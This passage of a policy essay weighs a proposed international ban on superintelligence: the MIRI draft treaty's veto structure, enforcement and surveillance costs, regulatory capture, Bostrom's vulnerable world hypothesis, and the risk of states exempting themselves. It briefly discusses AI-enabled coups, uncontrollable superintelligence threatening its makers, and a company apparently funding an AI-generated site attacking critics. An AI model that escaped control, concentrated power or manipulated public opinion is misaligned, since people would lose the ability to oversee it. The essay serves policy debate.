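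Many governments would rather not create a new regulator. Forkast reports that in early September all the G20 members endorsed principles that advise against regulatory bodies just for AI. In Congress, a draft bill described by Rep. Obernolte's office would instead give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a firm legal basis. An office inside an existing department can start work sooner, but it answers to a secretary who also has to promote American business.

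The MIRI draft agreement would create an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, and a technical body under a Director-General. The council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall the appointee. The table shows who could make the main decisions and who could block them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
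|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit immediately because of a security risk | Director-General | Either council member |
| Exempt a medical or other safe project | Director-General | Either council member |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Council, by consensus | Either council member |
| Amend the agreement | Council, by consensus | Either council member |
| Attack an illegal data centre | Any member country with credible evidence | Nobody beforehand, though the council reviews the attack later |

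China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country gather its own intelligence, with full access to the technical body's data. Even an inspection that both approve has limits. The host country has 24 hours to open the site, the individual inspectors need its approval, and it need not admit more than 20 such inspections a year. During those 24 hours, officials may watch the site and search people who leave, so nobody could remove 10,000 chips unseen, but staff could erase a good deal of evidence.

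Other countries could propose amendments and attend a conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who leads in AI and keeps decisions fast. It probably would keep decisions fast, but it would also bind more than 180 countries to rules that two could change, and those two could leave the technical body powerless by refusing to agree on its budget.

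### Pressures at home

As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unsupervised H100s has to fall equally fast, so supervision would spread to smaller machines. If the limit falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches the speed of a single RTX 4090 gaming card, about 1/96 that of 16 H100s, after ln(96)/ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until the limit reaches one gaming card |
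|---|---|
| 60×, the highest estimate that Barnett reports | 1.1 |
| 3×, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume | 4.2 |
| 1.4×, under a weak research ban | 14 |
| 1.1×, under a strong research ban | 48 |

The last two rates come from the earlier rough model of a research ban, so they are only a guide. If they are roughly right, restricting a few thousand specialists could spare everyone else from surveillance for decades. That is the best civil-liberties argument for a research ban, although the ban would limit the specialists' own freedom.

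If surveillance gradually expanded, the change would probably show up in an agency's statistics before it showed up in the law. Inspectors would visit more places and find violations in a smaller share of them, or prosecutors would start using the chip register in tax and drug cases. After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans to look for terrorists. In 2014, a federal oversight board said it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

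Barnett expects AI companies to lobby hard for looser rules, because their leaders tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it. The companies might also use their own models to persuade the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

Companies can also influence a regulator through their expertise. Most American civil servants earn less than about $200,000 a year, while AI companies have offered leading researchers many millions, so a regulator might have to rely on the companies' own engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some regulators have conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress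 split it up in 1974. An AI department under industry influence would grant more exemptions, lose senior officials to the companies it regulated, and raise its limits to just above what the largest companies planned to do.

Barnett classes public dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible, and thinks each makes the other worse. He expects restraint to require greater immediate sacrifices as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, and as investors build data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Job losses or serious misuse could instead turn the public against AI.

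He would reduce the pressure by letting people keep using existing models. That would make a ban easier to accept, but people would still depend on the data centres that run those models. An agency might hesitate to switch off a site suspected of illegal training if a hospital also relied on it. An early sign of this problem would be officials repeatedly renewing a temporary exemption.

A broad law with few inspectors also lets officials choose whom to pursue. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Under a research ban, a scientist who criticised the AI department might need its permission to keep working. Outsiders could detect favouritism by comparing the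 people the department prosecuted with everyone it found above the limit, but only if it published both lists.

Some states might refuse to lend police or share electricity records to help enforce a ban, as many cities refuse to help enforce immigration law. Others might want stricter rules than the federal government does. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the federal government stopped enforcing the ban, stricter states could partly take over, since many AI companies are in California. But Congress would have to say clearly that state laws remained valid.

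### Rivals abroad

According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Although Leahy and Alfour work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, they partly share this concern in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They think a country should outlaw superintelligence even if it acts alone, because a system nobody can control would threaten that country's own government. But they oppose giving up chips or existing kinds of AI unilaterally, since these bring military and economic strength. By that reasoning, Sanders and Casar are right to ban superintelligence now but should make their pause on weaker systems depend on what other countries do.

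Leahy and Alfour favour agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. But a few holdouts can delay such an agreement for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it has still not come into force because several have refused. An AI treaty could avoid this by taking effect once its members together own, say, 90 percent of the world's AI chips, without naming any country. The United States and China would still each have a veto in practice.

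*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic. It argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, since its own leaders would die too. It concedes that a leader might gamble if he saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The argument therefore holds only if leaders believe the odds are far worse than that, and many experts do not.

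*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that treaty members might have to use military force against countries whose leaders remain unconvinced, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. The MIRI draft would normally require sanctions and diplomacy before allowing cyber-attacks, seizure of chips and air strikes. The attacker would have to explain its aim publicly and stop once the threat was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against China or the United States, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war.

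Barnett thinks that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also act against others. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. He considers a refusal of inspections reversible, because a later government can accept them. He is more pessimistic if AI development spreads to many countries that follow neither Washington nor Beijing, or if the two go to war. Warning signs would include countries stockpiling chips before a treaty starts and declaring more and more of their data centres military secrets.

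### What American institutions did in 2026

The US government has already taken advanced models off the market without a licensing law. Anthropic withdrew two models after the Commerce Department's export order of 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said that this was not licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

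Officials quickly stopped access to two commercial products that ran on servers within their reach, which is encouraging evidence about effectiveness. They could not have done this with open-weight models. The evidence about accountability is much worse. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, and the public cannot judge whether the difference was due to the models or the companies.

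The White House has also relied on voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start before they have standards to check against. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment mainly risks embarrassment. The accord could still help train the auditors a ban would need.

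Campaigners have asked a court to halt further development of the most advanced AI models, which Congress has not done. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

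The nonprofits face a difficult case. Under California's main unfair-competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is hard when the harm hasn't happened yet. A judge who agreed with them would also have to decide which models were too advanced and supervise the companies without any inspectors. Courts would be better placed to enforce limits that Congress had already set. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and sue the regulator if it neglects a duty. A similar clause in an AI ban would make it harder for a president who opposed the ban to leave it unenforced.

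### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Ordinary police arrest most criminals after the crime, which would be too late if one person could destroy a civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball, which nobody can put back, is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

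Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point discover a "black ball", a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The danger comes from three features of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. No authority can reliably stop states from harming their common interests. And people's motives vary so much that a few would cause ruin even if they suffered greatly for it.

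Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people. To keep the chance of even one success to 1 percent, the police could fail to stop only about one attempt in 800,000. He doubts that governments could halt technology in general or change human motives enough to solve the problem. That leaves policing that stops nearly every attacker in advance, and global governance strong enough to restrain states.

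To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear. Software would analyze the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He does not say that his hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this system, and he warns that it could make tyranny much easier.

Superintelligence is not yet like Bostrom's easy bomb, since a frontier model may need 100,000 chips. If costs fell far enough, it could become worse, because someone who wanted only profit or a cure for cancer could cause the same disaster, and far more than one person in a million has such motives. Supporters of a ban hope to avoid Bostrom's choice between mass surveillance and disaster by keeping this one technology from being developed. He accepts that governments can usefully delay specific dangerous technologies, even if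 they cannot stop technology as a whole. If the ban failed to keep costs high, its supporters would face that choice after all.

Some critics reject the urn metaphor. The physicist David Deutsch had already argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that civilisations fall because they know too little, so slowing the growth of knowledge is itself dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *My techno-optimism* (2023) speeding up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, to make attacks less harmful. Scher and colleagues reply that attack will sometimes remain much cheaper than defence, as it may with biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. Defensive technology is worth having, but nobody has described a defence against a hostile superintelligence that would be easier to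 build than a ban would be to enforce.

Others fear that a world government set up to enforce a ban could itself be dangerous. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson warned that a single government could ruin everyone through one bad decision. He compared it to a person whose mood changes every month, who must get through about 1,000 moods without suicide to live to 83. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that past totalitarian states weakened when leaders died and when people compared their lives with those in freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

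These objections are strong against a world state that makes everyone wear a camera, but weaker against a treaty that leaves countries separate and mainly monitors large data centres. But the MIRI draft comes closer to what Hanson and Caplan fear in one respect, because two governments would jointly police a technology everywhere and could exclude everyone else from the decisions.

### Does a ban lead to authoritarian rule?

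A ban could give officials a register of powerful computers, a list of scientists to interview, control over some publications and perhaps a way to turn chips off remotely. Later governments, which nobody can foresee, would inherit any of these powers. If no disaster happened, officials could always say that their powers had prevented one. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably concentrate power and could undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly warn that trying to keep AI in a few hands would reduce competition and make society more fragile.

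Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. A ban would give societies time to create institutions that could manage such power. They add that many of the powers the plan requires would not be new, since the United States already spies extensively, restricts exports and inspects nuclear plants.

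If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* adds that states already regulate so much that one more prohibition would be "a drop in the bucket", and that nuclear treaties did not produce totalitarian states. But existing powers are less reassuring than they sound, since the phone-records programme and the Oppenheimer case grew out of them.

Critics can answer that the comparison assumes what they dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, and to remain under human control. If they are right, no small group is about to gain total power, and a ban would create real dangers without preventing any. Howard would spread the technology widely so that no single group could dominate. The comparison is also awkward for MIRI's researchers, because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, and a company could not use one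 to rule the world if it killed the company's owners.

The reply about concentrated power therefore applies mainly if MIRI is wrong about control but right that superintelligence is near. It is still useful to someone unsure about control, because the danger is either extinction or power concentrated in a few people, and a ban would prevent both. It does little to persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, because the ban's enforcement powers would begin immediately and its benefit may never come. Howard's alternative also has a serious gap, since giving everybody a system that nobody can control would not make the system safer.

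### If the state exempts itself

*If Anyone Builds It* insists that its treaty would bar governments as well as companies from building superintelligence. The argument that a ban would not lead to authoritarianism depends heavily on this. A state that outlawed private development but continued its own would have both the chip register and the most powerful AI. The one to ten people whom MIRI worries about would then be government officials instead of company executives.

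Rulers have usually needed soldiers, police and civil servants to obey them, and mass refusal has ended some coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. One of the main dangers they identify is that a small group could get exclusive access to the strongest systems. Exempting the state from the ban would give a small group that access. The enforcing agency would also have a reason to enforce the ban most strictly against whoever threatened the government's lead.

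Supporters of exempting government programmes can argue that someone must study dangerous systems, and that a guarded government laboratory would do so more safely than dozens of companies. A state may also refuse to stop its own development until it can verify that its rivals have stopped. These arguments support small, supervised safety experiments better than they support a race towards superintelligence. An exempt programme would undermine verification, because foreign inspectors could not tell its permitted work from a violation.

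Partial exemptions are likely even under a universal ban. The MIRI draft would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might consider this unfair. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban to keep some outside it. A government that helps enforce the ban could therefore be running the most dangerous hidden site.

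### Safeguards and what they cost

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a ban. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years because Congress did not renew it. The legal authority behind the phone-records programme also had expiry dates, but Congress extended it repeatedly before it lapsed in 2020. For a superintelligence ban, one failed vote could be irreversible. If a ban must be renewed every five years and each vote has a 90 percent chance of success, its chance of surviving the three votes needed to last 20 years is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. Congress could reduce this risk by making the prohibition permanent and putting expiry dates only on the intrusive powers, such as interviews and access to electricity records.

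Scher and colleagues would end the restrictions they propose once certain conditions were met, including strong protection against misuse and years of success in making AI systems safe. Conditions suit this purpose better than a fixed date, but someone has to decide when they have been met, and officials whose jobs depend on the ban should not decide alone.

Judicial warrants protect people from searches based on a hunch or a grudge, but a secret court can become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that oversees American intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11, although it also made the government change some of them. Warrants also take time, and a large illegal training run may last only days. Intelligence law already lets officials begin surveillance in an emergency if they apply to the court within seven days. An AI law could let them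 switch off a suspected cluster on the same terms, and require compensation if the judge found no good reason for the shutdown.

Publishing thresholds lets people know what is legal and makes favouritism easier to spot, but it also lets violators know how large a cluster they can run without supervision. An agency could publish every limit, exemption and prosecution while keeping its detection methods secret. It could also report how many places it searched and how many violations it found. The secrecy of the 2026 testing framework shows how little outsiders can judge without such figures.

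Independent reviewers could examine what the agency must keep secret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which criticised the phone-records programme, had access to classified files and published its findings. In January 2025, Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to act officially. A review board for AI would need protection from such dismissals, its own technical staff and the right to report directly to Congress. It would also have to be small, because each person with access might leak a dangerous method.

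Multilateral control would stop one country from using the ban against the rest, but it can lead to deadlock, as with the vetoes in the MIRI council. The council could let a neutral panel order inspections unless both members, China and the United States, objected, so that neither could block an inspection alone. This would help the two countries trust each other, if they agreed to it. It would do much less for a scientist in either country whose own government misused the list of researchers, because the other government would have little reason to object.
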